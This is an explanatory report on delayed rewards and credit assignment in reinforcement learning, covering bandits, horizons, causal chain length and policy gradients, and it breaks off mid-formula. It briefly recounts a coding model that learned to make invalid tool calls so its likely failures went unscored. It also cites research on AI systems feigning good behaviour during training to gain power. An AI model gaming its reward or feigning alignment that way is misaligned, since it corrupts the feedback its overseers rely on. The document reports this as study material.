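# Delayed rewards and chains of action: when late outcomes train AI systems to look further ahead

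## Rewards, actions and episodes

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving scores for what follows. The program is the *agent*, and everything it deals with is its *environment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which the agent observes part of the environment and takes an *action*, the action changes the state of the environment, and the agent may then receive a *reward*, which is a single number. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training changes those probabilities to raise the expected total reward.

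What counts as one action is partly a modelling choice. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and a researcher can treat each token, each use of a tool, or the whole reply as one action. For a system that sets prices, it is natural to count each price decision as one action, however much text or calculation goes into it.

An *episode*, such as a game of chess, is one run of activity from a starting situation to an end. The next episode starts afresh, whatever happened in the last one. When a task has no natural end, the developers have to pick one.

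Many tasks have no sensible score for intermediate steps. A developer could reward a chess program for every piece it captures, but the program might then learn to capture pieces and lose games. It is safer to reward only the win. An *outcome-based reward* is a training score that developers compute from the final result, without scoring the steps that led to it.

### How a reward changes behaviour

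The agent acts with its current policy until the episode ends, and the training program records each situation and the action the policy chose there. When the reward arrives, the program compares it with a baseline, such as the average reward of earlier episodes. If the reward is above the baseline, the program adjusts the network slightly to make the recorded actions more probable in similar situations. If it is below, the program makes them less probable. A bigger gap produces a bigger adjustment. Because luck affects individual rewards, training needs many episodes before the better actions become more probable than the worse ones.

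This procedure strengthens whatever came before good scores, whether or not the developers intended it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case from the software company Cursor. Its coding model, Composer, often calls tools, for example to read a file. The developers at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. A failed attempt at a hard task would normally have received a negative reward, but it received none if it contained an invalid call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

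A reward that follows a single action clearly belongs to that action, but when one reward follows forty actions, the training program needs some way to divide it among them. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a reward is called *credit assignment*, a problem the computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised in 1961. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions in every state and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches one particular square. Its first action alone determines whether it gets there. The simplest training rule nevertheless gives the same credit to every action in the episode, so it strengthens the irrelevant later moves along with the decisive one. These errors cancel in the long run, because both of the later alternatives lead to the same reward, but it takes data for them to do so.

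A common refinement adds a *critic*, a second learned function that estimates how much reward is still to come from each intermediate situation. The training program can then credit an action for improving that estimate, instead of relying on the final score alone. But the critic has to learn its estimates from the same rare final scores, which remains hard. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which proposes a new critic method for language agents, describes reliable credit for intermediate actions as a central unsolved difficulty, especially for decisions far from the end of the run. Its method raised success rates by at most 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks.

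### One step or many

Suppose a shop uses an AI system as a *pricing adviser*. The adviser recommends a price for one product, and the staff charge that price for thirty days. The shop then calculates its profit for the period, which is the adviser's reward. A second shop uses an AI system as a *shop manager*, which sets the price itself every morning for thirty days. Its reward is that shop's profit over the same period. Both systems receive their reward thirty days after their first action, but the manager acts another twenty-nine times in between, while the adviser takes no further action.

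The adviser faces a *one-step problem*, which theorists call a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner chooses an action and earns a reward for it. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, assume throughout that today's decisions do not affect tomorrow's choices or rewards, and conclude that the learner never needs to plan for the future. The difficulty is that the learner has to try actions whose value it does not know, and each trial of a poor action earns less than a better-known action would have. If the learner sees some information before it chooses, such as the season or last year's sales, the problem is a *contextual bandit*. It is still a one-step problem, because the action does not influence what information the learner sees next.

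The shop manager, by contrast, helps to create the situations it faces later. A low price on Monday can empty the shelf by Tuesday, and it may also teach customers to wait for the next sale. The usual mathematical model for this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of situations, called states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives, for every state and action, the reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include whatever still matters from the past. In the shop, that means the remaining stock and the habits customers have formed. The price that earns the most on Monday may not be the best one, because earning less on Monday can leave the manager in a better position on Tuesday. Training on the final profit will favour policies that give up earnings early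 when doing so increases the final profit.

Lattimore and Szepesvári list dynamic pricing among the applications of bandits. Customers arrive one after another, and the learner sets a price for each and observes only whether the customer buys. This is a long series of one-step problems provided that the price one customer pays does not change what later customers do. That assumption holds well enough for some shops, but probably not for a shop with limited stock or regular customers.

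Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated business that resembles the shop manager's closely. A language model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 simulated mornings, and the simulator grades it once, after the last day, on the change in the value of the business. Earlier purchases come back to the model by several routes:

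- Empty shelves hide the demand of walk-in shoppers who left without buying, so the sales records understate what the business could have sold.
- Restaurants and caterers that receive short deliveries cut their own orders, and the loss shows up weeks later.
- Emergency purchases, at about two and a half times the wholesale price, keep those customers supplied but use up the cash for future stock.

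Of 16 leading models, only three did better on average than a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes and never changes its method. In part of the study, Bansal and colleagues looked at 323 runs, by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these runs, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall, but in only 12 of those did it also protect all six customer accounts within three days of writing this. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show what training on the final grade would do. The results do suggest that recognising a consequence of one's earlier actions is much easier than acting on it in time.

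The same simulation shows how loosely the word "episode" can be used. A new conversation starts each morning, and the model can learn what happened earlier only from the business records and its own notes. A developer might naturally call each conversation an episode, but the grade covers all 90 conversations.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on this subject use "horizon" in at least four senses, two of which appear in the claim that long-horizon training produces long-horizon agents.

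In bandit theory, the horizon is the number of rounds the learner plays. If developers train the pricing adviser on 10,000 recommendations, its horizon in this sense is 10,000. That doesn't make the adviser far-sighted, because each recommendation is a separate decision.

In the theory of Markov decision processes, the horizon is usually the number of steps in an episode. The adviser's horizon is one step and the manager's is thirty. Horizon in this sense measures decisions rather than time, so an agent that sets thirty prices in a minute has the same horizon as the manager.

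*Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Long Horizon Rewards* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "horizon" for both the total number of rounds and how far back an action can lie and still affect the current reward. Only a few of the actions within that range may matter. The reward depends jointly on those that do, and if there is exactly one, the model reduces to an ordinary delayed reward.

Another sense comes from the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.9, delaying a reward by one step reduces it to 90 percent of its value, and delaying it by ten steps reduces it to about 35 percent. A factor near 0 makes an agent short-sighted, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and a factor near 1 gives later rewards more weight. Researchers convert the discount factor into a number of steps in more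 than one way. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with imperfect models, divides 1 by (1 minus the discount factor), which gives 10 steps for a factor of 0.9. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, instead uses the number of steps an agent must plan ahead to account for a chosen share of the available return. For a share of 90 percent, the same discount factor gives 22 steps.

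The shop manager's only reward comes after the thirtieth price, so the first price receives about 5 percent of the last one's weight with a daily factor of 0.9, and about 75 percent with a factor of 0.99.

Developers sometimes choose a discount factor for reasons other than how much they think the future matters. A factor below 1 is mathematically convenient because it keeps the total reward finite in tasks that never end. Lowering the factor also shortens the agent's effective horizon, which can help when data are scarce. According to *POMRL*, an agent that plans with a model learned from little data does best with a shorter horizon, and the best horizon lengthens as data accumulate. A low factor may therefore reflect the limits of the data more than the developers' aims.

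The last sense of "horizon" applies to the trained agent. Its *motivational horizon* is how far into the future it aims to affect outcomes. Joe Carlsmith uses "horizon" this way in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power. He calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns outcomes after the period that training actively pressures the model to optimize over, and he warns that this period may differ from what developers would intuitively call an episode.

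| Sense of "horizon" | Pricing adviser | Shop manager |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of a bandit problem | 10,000, if training covers 10,000 recommendations | Does not apply, since the daily prices affect one another |
| Steps in an episode | 1 | 30 |
| Reach of a discount factor of 0.9 per action | Nothing to discount, since no further action follows | About 10 days, or 22 if nine tenths of the return must count |
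| How far ahead the trained agent cares | The set-up does not fix it | The set-up does not fix it |

Developers can determine the first three rows from the training set-up, but they have to study the agent to determine the last. A manager could earn an excellent thirty-day profit from habits such as never letting the shelf run empty, without representing the thirtieth day. An agent could also conceivably end up caring about consequences later than any that affected its reward.

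### Why the question arises now

Developers of recommender systems have worked with delayed rewards for some time. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) addresses a case where a user's satisfaction can take several weeks to measure fully. Language models, by contrast, have learned mostly from tasks that a computer can grade immediately, such as mathematics problems or programs with automatic tests.

That has begun to change. Cursor now retrains Composer on the responses of real users, and Jackson and colleagues report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Researchers have also started to train forecasting agents on real events, with rewards that arrive a day after the forecast (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *FutureWorld*).

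Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect later agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Users would then give feedback less often, and would judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is a company's expectation about its own product, though a plausible one. If it proves right, the model will wait longer for its reward and take many more actions before receiving it. A developer who then noticed that the model had started to plan further ahead could not tell from that alone whether the longer wait or the larger number of actions was responsible.

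## Three ways to measure the distance between an action and its reward

A reward can be far from an action because weeks pass before it arrives, or because the agent takes many other actions in the meantime. Neither the delay nor the number of actions in between shows how many of the agent's actions the reward depended on.

*Wall-clock delay* is the calendar time between an action and the reward credited to it. The other two measures count the agent's *own actions*, which are those chosen by the policy in training, not events in its environment. It can be hard to say which actions qualify when the work spreads over separately trained sessions. *Step delay* is the number of own actions the agent takes between an action and its reward, whether or not they affect the reward. *Causal chain length* is the number of own actions, including the credited one, that shape the rewarded outcome.

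The definition of causal chain length used here is original to this report. Pignatelli and colleagues found no formal agreement among researchers on how to diagnose delayed effects in a task, but they distinguish two reasons an outcome may come late. Sometimes success requires further actions after the important one, which makes the causal chain long. Other times the agent only observes the outcome late, and its later decisions hardly influence that outcome. Behavioural psychologists call this second case delayed reinforcement.

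The pricing adviser recommends one price and the profit figure arrives thirty days later, so the wall-clock delay is thirty days, the step delay is 0 and the causal chain length is 1. For the shop manager's first price, the wall-clock delay is also thirty days, but the step delay is 29 and the chain length is 30. The manager's last price has a wall-clock delay of one day and a step delay of 0. Its chain length is still 30, because the reward is the profit for the whole period, which depends on all thirty prices.

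If the adviser instead serves thirty separate shops and advises a new one each morning, it makes twenty-nine more recommendations before the first shop's profit arrives. The step delay of its first recommendation rises from 0 to 29, so both the step delay and the wall-clock delay now match those of the manager's first price. The chain length is still 1, as long as the shops don't compete for customers, and it is now the only measure that distinguishes the adviser from the manager.

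### The replacement test

A later action belongs to the chain if replacing it with another available action, while holding the first action fixed, would change the rewarded outcome. If the adviser had recommended $6 instead of $5 to the second shop, the first shop would have earned the same profit, so that recommendation is not part of the first shop's chain. If the manager had charged $6 instead of $5 on the tenth day, it would have sold a different number of items that day and had a different stock on the eleventh, so the tenth day's price is part of the chain.

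The test must compare expected outcomes, or two simulator runs with the same random events, because two months in a real shop will differ by luck even if the prices are identical. After the replaced action, the agent should continue with its usual policy, since an action can affect the outcome by changing what the agent does later. The test also needs several replacements and several first actions, because a later action may matter only in some circumstances. If a very low first price empties the shelf for good by the twentieth day, the last ten prices change nothing and the chain is at most twenty actions long, but after a higher first price all thirty may matter.

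Replacing one action at a time can also miss the effect of actions that back each other up. Suppose the manager places two orders for new stock, and either would have been enough. Cancelling only one doesn't change sales, so the tester has to cancel both to see their effect.

For most real tasks, nobody can run all these comparisons. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that causal influence is a reliable measure of an action's credit but is hard to learn from experience, because experience mostly shows which actions and outcomes occur together. Training programs therefore use cruder estimates. The replacement test is mainly useful before training, for describing a task whose behavior a developer knows or can work out.

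### What counts as one action

Two of the three measures count actions, so their values depend on how an action is defined. Suppose the adviser is a language model that writes 400 tokens, most of them reasoning, and ends with a price. If each token is an action, the first token has a step delay of 399. The chain length may be as high as 400, since a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different price. If the whole reply is one action, the step delay is 0 and the chain length is 1. The wall-clock delay is thirty days either way.

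A larger unit shortens the chain. If a developer treats the shop manager's whole thirty-day session as one action, the chain length falls from 30 to 1. Any task becomes a one-step problem if the unit is large enough, so a claim about chain length means little without a fixed unit.

A sensible rule is that an action ends when the environment can respond. This fits Pignatelli and colleagues' description of an action as the agent's interface with its environment. No customer reacts to the adviser's 200th token, so the whole reply is one action. Under the simplest training method, treating it as 400 small actions leads to the same update. Customers react to Monday's price before the manager sets Tuesday's, so setting each price is a separate action. When a coding agent calls a tool, the result comes back before the agent decides what to do next, so each call is also a separate action.

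Under this rule, a forecasting agent that looks up five sources and then makes a prediction has taken six actions, all of which may affect its score. It takes all six before the wait for the outcome begins, so its last action has a step delay of 0, however many days it takes for the event to happen.

### Contributions that add up and contributions that interact

Two tasks with the same chain length can make quite different demands on an agent. Take an agent that chooses two actions, *a*₁ and then *a*₂, and receives a reward *Y* at the end. In the simplest case the contributions are independent:

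*Y* = *f*(*a*₁) + *g*(*a*₂)

Suppose *a*₁ is the price of bread and *a*₂ is the price of paint, and the two products have separate customers. The higher bread price earns $120 instead of $100, and the better paint price earns $80 instead of $50. The higher bread price adds $20 to the total whatever the agent charges for paint, so the agent can find the best bread price without considering paint. Both prices affect the reward, so the chain length is 2, but the task consists of two one-step problems with a shared score. The shared score slows learning, because a $20 difference is harder to detect when the total also swings by $30 with the paint price. These swings average out with enough data, provided that the agent doesn't choose its paint price based on its bread price.

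The contributions interact when the agent must pick up a key before it can open a door with a reward of 1 behind it. Suppose picking up the key gives a reward of −0.1. If the agent goes on to open the door with probability *p*, picking up the key is worth *p* − 0.1 on average, while leaving it is worth 0. The best first action therefore depends on what the agent does later. An agent that opens the door only one time in twenty loses 0.05 on average by picking up the key, so training will discourage it from doing so, even though picking up the key and opening the door would together earn 0.9. Pignatelli and colleagues likewise note that picking up a key means little if the policy does not go on to open the door.

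*Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from a diving game. Surfacing with a rescued diver brings extra oxygen, which is valuable only if the player then uses it to stay underwater longer and score more points.

The later action can also be taken by another agent. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), several agents need to open doors, but there is only one key. An agent that has used the key gives up nothing by keeping it, but the group earns its larger reward only if the agent drops the key and the others use it. As before, the value of dropping the key depends on later actions, but the replacement test doesn't count them because other agents choose them.

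A reward that breaks down into a sum does not guarantee independence, which also requires that the earlier action leave the later terms unchanged. The standard version of the key-and-door problem is *Key-to-Door*, a small video-game task in three phases. The agent can first reach a key, then collects apples for immediate rewards, and finally reaches a door that gives a reward only if the agent took the key. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that the final reward can be viewed as a sum with one term for each step. But each term depends on the agent's situation as well as its action, and having the key changes the agent's situation at the door.

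### Memory length and credit assignment length

Ni and colleagues wanted to explain why transformers did well in reinforcement learning. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can refer directly to anything within a window of earlier inputs. Transformers might have helped agents remember old observations or work out which old actions deserved credit. Many tasks researchers used at the time mixed the two, so Ni and colleagues defined a length for each.

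The *memory length* of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations and actions that its choice depends on. If the agent would choose the same way after forgetting everything older than five steps, its memory length is at most 5. Ni and colleagues also define memory lengths for the rewards and for the changes in the environment, and prove that an optimal policy needs no more memory than the larger of the two. Researchers can often work out these two lengths from the rules of a task, without first finding the optimal policy.

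*Credit assignment length* looks forward from an action. Write *G*ₙ(*a*) for the expected total reward over the next *n* steps if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The credit assignment length of a situation is the smallest *n* for which

*G*ₙ(*a*\*) > *G*ₙ(*a*′)

where *a*\* is a best action in the long run and *a*′ stands for every inferior one. In other words, it is the number of steps before the better choice starts to show in the rewards. A policy's length is the largest value among the situations it encounters, and a task's length is the smallest value among its optimal policies. If a better action pays off at once, the length is 1. If a task has *T* steps and its only reward comes at the end, the length is *T*.

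Ni and colleagues built two versions of the *T-maze*, a long corridor that ends in a junction with a possible goal on either side, to test memory and credit assignment separately. In the passive version, the agent sees at the start which side is correct and has to remember it until it reaches the junction. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind a steady pace along the corridor, so a bad move lowers its reward immediately. The memory length is the whole episode, but the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the clue is one square to the left of the start, so the agent has to begin by stepping away from the junction. That step makes no difference to the rewards until the final turn, so the credit assignment length, like the memory length, is the whole episode. A perfect agent earns 1 in either version, and one that walks straight to the junction and guesses earns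 0.5 on average.

The agents with transformers solved the passive maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. Agents with an LSTM, an older, recurrent type of network that reads one step at a time and keeps a running summary, began to fail at 250 steps. Four years earlier, Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) had tested a recurrent network on a similar maze in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*. It did well up to 30 steps but no better than chance beyond that, because its training passed error signals back over only 30 steps.

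In the active maze, the transformers did better than the other type of network at around 100 steps, and adding layers helped up to about that length but not beyond. Both types failed once the length reached 250. Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment, since the same transformers had enough memory for the passive maze and reached the junction in the active one.

That reasoning is fairly convincing, but it leaves out the discount factor, which was 0.99 in all their experiments. Reading the clue raises the expected final reward by 0.5. Over 250 steps, discounting shrinks this gain to about 0.04 at the agent's first step. Some of the failure may therefore be due to how little the distant reward was worth in training, rather than to difficulty in tracing it back. The networks were also small by today's standards, with at most four layers.

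Key-to-Door gave a similar result, with both types of network struggling at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues lengthened only the apple phase. Collecting apples doesn't affect whether the door gives a reward, so the longer versions increased the step delay without adding to the actions needed to get the key and reach the door. This is good evidence that step delay alone can make learning harder. The active maze doesn't isolate this effect, because a longer corridor also requires the agent to get more steps right.

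Later work has added more to the results on memory than to those on credit assignment. *RLBenchNet* (2025), a comparison of network types, found that only Mamba-2 and some newer transformer variants solved its long memory tasks. Transformer-XL, one of those variants, and two versions of Mamba also did well at fetching a key to open a door, where LSTMs struggled. That task takes place on an eight-by-eight grid, so the result probably applies more to moderate distances, where Ni and colleagues also found transformers ahead, than to distances of hundreds of steps.

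*Memo* (2025) proposes a transformer with a compressed memory and argues that transformers do make credit assignment more efficient, because later steps send learning signals directly to early memories. It tests its model in a T-maze of length 2,000, where the agent can only move forward until it reaches the junction. Only the last action can be right or wrong, so the credit assignment length is 1 by Ni and colleagues' definition, and the maze tests memory. *Decision Titan* (2026) also uses the T-maze to test memory, on a much smaller scale. Its model can see only the last five steps but recalls a clue from six steps back, which a standard model of the same kind could not do.

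### The umbrella task

bsuite, a collection of small tests by Osband and colleagues, contains a task that completely separates step delay from chain length. The task is based on someone who decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella and finds out only at the end of the day whether that was right. The agent's first action determines the final reward. Its later actions change nothing, and it receives random rewards along the way that don't depend on any action. Osband and colleagues varied the length of the task from 1 to 100 steps.

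In a 100-step episode, the first action has a step delay of 99. If the first action is fixed, changing any of the other 99 doesn't change the final reward, so the causal chain length is 1. Yet Ni and colleagues give the task a credit assignment length equal to the whole episode, because the better first action doesn't lead to a higher reward until the end. They also give Key-to-Door a length equal to its whole episode, although in that task the agent has to use the key after picking it up.

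The passive T-maze shows the opposite mismatch. The agent has just enough time to reach the goal, so one wrong step in the corridor makes it miss the final reward. All its actions belong to the chain, but the credit assignment length is 1 because each mistake brings an immediate penalty.

| Task | Step delay from first action to final reward | Causal chain length | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
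| Pricing adviser, one shop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shop manager | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Umbrella task, 100 steps | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Passive T-maze, 1,500 steps | 1,499 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Active T-maze, 250 steps | 249 | 250 | 250 |

When the only informative reward comes at the end, credit assignment length is the step delay plus one. Immediate penalties reduce it, but the number of actions that shape the outcome doesn't affect it. Ni and colleagues wanted to measure how far a training program has to carry information back from a reward to an action, and in the umbrella task that distance is a hundred steps. The agent in that task only has to get one action right, so a credit assignment length of 100 doesn't imply that an agent has to coordinate a hundred actions.

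The irrelevant actions still make the task harder to learn, because the simplest training rule gives them as much credit as the first action. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most methods give more credit to actions close to the reward, which in the umbrella task are the irrelevant ones. The random rewards along the way further obscure which action mattered. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that credit assignment length doesn't account for this noise.

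### Combining delay and chain length

The phrase "delayed reward" can refer to a long wait or to a long series of actions. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that researchers often use it for credit assignment problems, in which a designer has gathered all the reward into one late score. In traffic light control, for example, many actions affect journey times, and it is difficult to say how much a single light contributed to congestion at a given moment, so the designer scores the average journey time at the end.

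A table with one row for each length of wait and one column for each kind of chain keeps the two apart.

| | One own action shapes the outcome | Many own actions shape the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Short wait** (seconds to hours) | A program names a handwritten digit and learns at once whether it was right | A coding agent works for an hour and receives one score at the end |
| **Long wait** (days to months) | A recommender suggests something to a user and learns weeks later how satisfied the user is | A model runs a wholesale business for 90 days and receives one grade |

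The digit task comes from bsuite, where the reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Credit Assignment*, an online explainer, describes the coding agent reading, searching and editing files for an hour, over hundreds of steps, before it receives a single score. *Impatient Bandits* deals with systems like the recommender, which belongs in the left-hand column only if one suggestion doesn't affect how the user responds to the next. That is doubtful for someone who uses the service every day.

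The umbrella task has a hundred steps, but it belongs in the upper left-hand cell alongside the digits because a computer runs through the steps quickly and only one of them matters. The pricing adviser and the shop manager both belong in the bottom row, one on each side.

Bansal and colleagues simulated the wholesale business, and its place in the table depends on whether the delay is measured in simulated or real time. The simulator can run through the ninety days faster than real time, so the grade may arrive soon after the model's first purchase, which would put the simulation beside the coding agent. A model running a real wholesaler would face the same chain of decisions, but its developers would have to wait three months for each grade.

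## Why a late reward for one action is still a one-step problem

If a reward takes three months to arrive, the developer can't use it to update the policy until then. But if the reward depends on a single action, the update is the same as it would have been had the reward arrived on the first day. This follows from the *policy gradient*, the formula behind most training on outcome-based rewards.

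### The update for a single action

The pricing adviser sees a situation *s*, such as the season and last year's sales, and recommends a price *a*. Its policy gives each price a probability π(*a* | *s*), which depends on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the average profit that follows price *a* in situation *s*, the adviser's expected reward is

*J* = Σ π(*a* | *s*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

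where the sum runs over all the prices it could recommend. The gradient, written ∇*J*, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Changing the parameters changes how often the adviser recommends a price, but not what a shop earns at that price, so only the probabilities contribute:

∇*J* = Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) ∇π(*a* | *s*)

The training program can't compute this sum directly, because it observes a profit only for the price the adviser actually recommended. A rule of calculus, ∇π = π ∇log π, turns the sum into an average over recommendations:

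∇*J* = E[*R* ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *R* is the observed profit and E stands for the average. The probabilities of all the prices always add up to 1, so raising some means lowering others, and the average of ∇log π is exactly zero. The program can therefore subtract any baseline *b* that doesn't depend on the chosen price, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average:

∇*J* = E[(*R* − *b*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

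This formula does not include the time at which *R* arrives. The program stores the situation and the price, waits for the shop's accounts, and then does the calculation.

Suppose the adviser currently chooses between $5 and $6 with equal probability, and raising a single parameter makes $6 more likely. A month at $6 earns $460 on average, a month at $5 earns $400, and the baseline is $430. For this kind of parameter, ∇log π is 0.5 when the adviser picks $6 and −0.5 when it picks $5. The average update is 30 × 0.5 = 15 after picking $6 and −30 × −0.5 = 15 after picking $5, so both choices move the parameter towards $6 by the same amount. The update is the same whether a simulator produces the $460 in thirty seconds or a shop takes thirty days to earn it.

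To do well, the adviser has to anticipate thirty days of demand. It may need to account for a holiday in the third week, or for customers who buy once and don't return. But this prediction doesn't involve any later decisions by the adviser. The price also doesn't affect which situation the adviser sees next, so the gradient over many situations is the average of the gradients for each.

The formula assumes the policy hasn't changed since it chose the action, but the developers may have updated it many times during a long wait for the reward.

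### What the derivation takes for granted

The program has to know which action a reward belongs to. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) assumes that each piece of feedback carries a timestamp identifying its decision. Without the timestamp, the program might credit one shop's profit to the price it recommended to another. The unrelated shop's profit doesn't depend on that price, so on average it doesn't push the policy in any direction. If the program mixes up one profit in five at random, the average update shrinks by a fifth and learning takes longer.

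Systematic mistakes do more damage. If the program credits each sale to the most recent price it recommended, and a price makes customers postpone their purchases, the next price will get credit for those sales. When rewards are either 0 or 1, a learner may also be unable to tell a failure from a success that hasn't arrived yet, as *Delayed Feedback in Generalised Linear Bandits Revisited* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2023) explains. One remedy is to count every reward that takes too long as zero, but this puts actions with slow successes at a disadvantage.

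Matching each reward exactly to its action is not always necessary. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) describes earlier work on learners that receive only the total reward arriving in each round, with no information about which actions produced it. When given the average delay, these learners have guarantees comparable to those of learners given timestamps.

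The derivation also assumes that the adviser's later actions don't affect the reward. If the adviser could revise its price after fifteen days, the best opening price would depend on what it did later, just as the value of the key depended on whether the agent later opened the door. The task would then be a multi-step problem, because the average profit after an opening price would depend on the policy, and training would change both.

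Actions on other cases can affect an action's reward even when they happen at the same time. Suppose the adviser serves two shops on the same street. If both charge $6, each earns $500, and if both charge $5, each earns $450. If only one charges $5, it earns $560 and the other earns $350. Each shop therefore earns more at $5, whatever the other charges. If the program credits each recommendation with that shop's own profit, training will lead both shops to charge $5, and each will earn $50 less than if both charged $6. Crediting each recommendation with the combined profit would fix this, but the program could then no longer treat the shops as separate problems.

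*Impatient Bandits* rules out such effects by assuming that a user's listening depends only on the recommendation that user received, not on what other users received. This assumption is harder to defend when a system makes several recommendations to the same person, or when people act on a forecast and so change the outcome it predicts.

The last assumption is about discounting. If the program discounts rewards by the day and every reward takes equally long, they all shrink in the same proportion and the gradient keeps its direction. If some actions bring their reward sooner than others, the ranking of the actions can change. With a daily factor of 0.99, $100 after ten days counts as about $90, while $110 after forty days counts as about $74, so training would favour the action that earns less. The problem would still have one step, but its reward would differ from the one the shop cares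 about.

### One response or five hundred tokens

Under the simplest training rule, it makes no difference whether a developer treats a language model's response as one action or each of its tokens as an action. A calculation for a 500-token response shows why.

Let *x* be the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*₅₀₀ the tokens of the response *y*. The model chooses each token after seeing the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole response is a product:

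π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × π(*y*₅₀₀ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₄₉₉)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∇log π(*y* | *x*) = ∇log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + … + ∇log π(*y*₅₀₀ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*₄₉₉)

Multiplying both sides by (*R* − *b*) gives the update for one large action on the left and the update for 500 small actions that all receive the same credit on the right. The two are equal for every response, not just on average. Calling the response one action therefore doesn't make it easier to learn which parts of the reasoning helped.

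Two studies that train language models to forecast events illustrate both descriptions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) writes the objective of one of its methods, ReMax, as a single score for the response multiplied by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) defines the action as the model's final stated probability and treats the reasoning as an internal computation, but it still applies the gradient to every token.

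Some training methods depart from the identity. GRPO, for example, samples several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. In its standard form, it divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens, so a token in a 100-token response counts five times as much as a token in a 500-token response with the same score. It also limits how much an update can gain from changing any one token's probability, which treats tokens as separate units. A per-token discount factor would have an even larger effect. At 0.99, the first of 500 tokens would receive 0.7 percent of the last one's weight. These are all features of the training method and don't change the task.

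What matters for the task, as in the earlier rule for counting actions, is whether the environment responds between them. Suppose an agent takes an action *a*₁, observes a response *o*, and then takes a second action *a*₂. The log-probability of this sequence has three parts:

log π(*a*₁ | *s*) + log P(*o* | *s*, *a*₁) + log π(*a*₂ | *s*, *a*₁, *o*)

The middle part belongs to the environment and contains no parameters that training can adjust, so its gradient is zero. FutureWorld, a training system for forecasting agents by Han and colleagues, applies this by treating the agent's search queries as actions and leaving the text that the search tool returns out of the calculation.

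With the middle part gone, the gradient is a sum of terms with equal credit, just as it was for tokens, so you can't tell from the formula alone whether a task has one step or several. That depends on where *o* comes from. A model that writes a 500-token response learns nothing new from outside while it writes, so it could in principle choose the complete text at the start. An agent that searches before forecasting can't do this, because it doesn't know what the search will return, and its first query affects what it knows when it makes its next choice.

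The same test applies to the shop manager. If it had to set all thirty daily prices on the first morning, it would face a one-step problem with an enormous number of possible actions.

### What the delay costs the learner

A late reward still hurts performance, because the learner has to keep acting before it knows how its recent actions turned out. Bandit theorists measure this loss with *regret*, the difference between the reward the learner collected and what it would have collected by always choosing the best action.

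Joulani and colleagues found that the cost depends on how the outcomes come about. In a *stochastic* problem, each action's outcomes come from a fixed distribution, independently of one another. They prove that in this case

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ *G*ᵢ

where Δᵢ is how much less action *i* earns on average than the best action, and *G*ᵢ is the largest number of rewards for action *i* that are missing at any one time, averaged over possible runs. Their method takes an ordinary bandit algorithm and keeps a queue of arrived rewards for each action. When the algorithm asks for an action whose queue contains a reward, it receives that reward immediately. When the queue is empty, the method keeps taking the same action in the real environment until a reward for it arrives. The algorithm inside never notices any delay.

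Suppose the adviser serves a new shop each morning, receives that shop's profit figure thirty days later, and again has to learn that $6 earns $60 more than $5. At most thirty rewards are missing at once, so the delay adds at most 30 × $60 = $1,800 to the regret. This limit is the same whether the adviser serves a hundred shops or ten thousand.

In an *adversarial* problem, the theory makes no assumption about the outcomes, which may change from round to round as if an opponent had picked them. The bound then becomes

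regret with delay ≤ (*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* / (*G* + 1))

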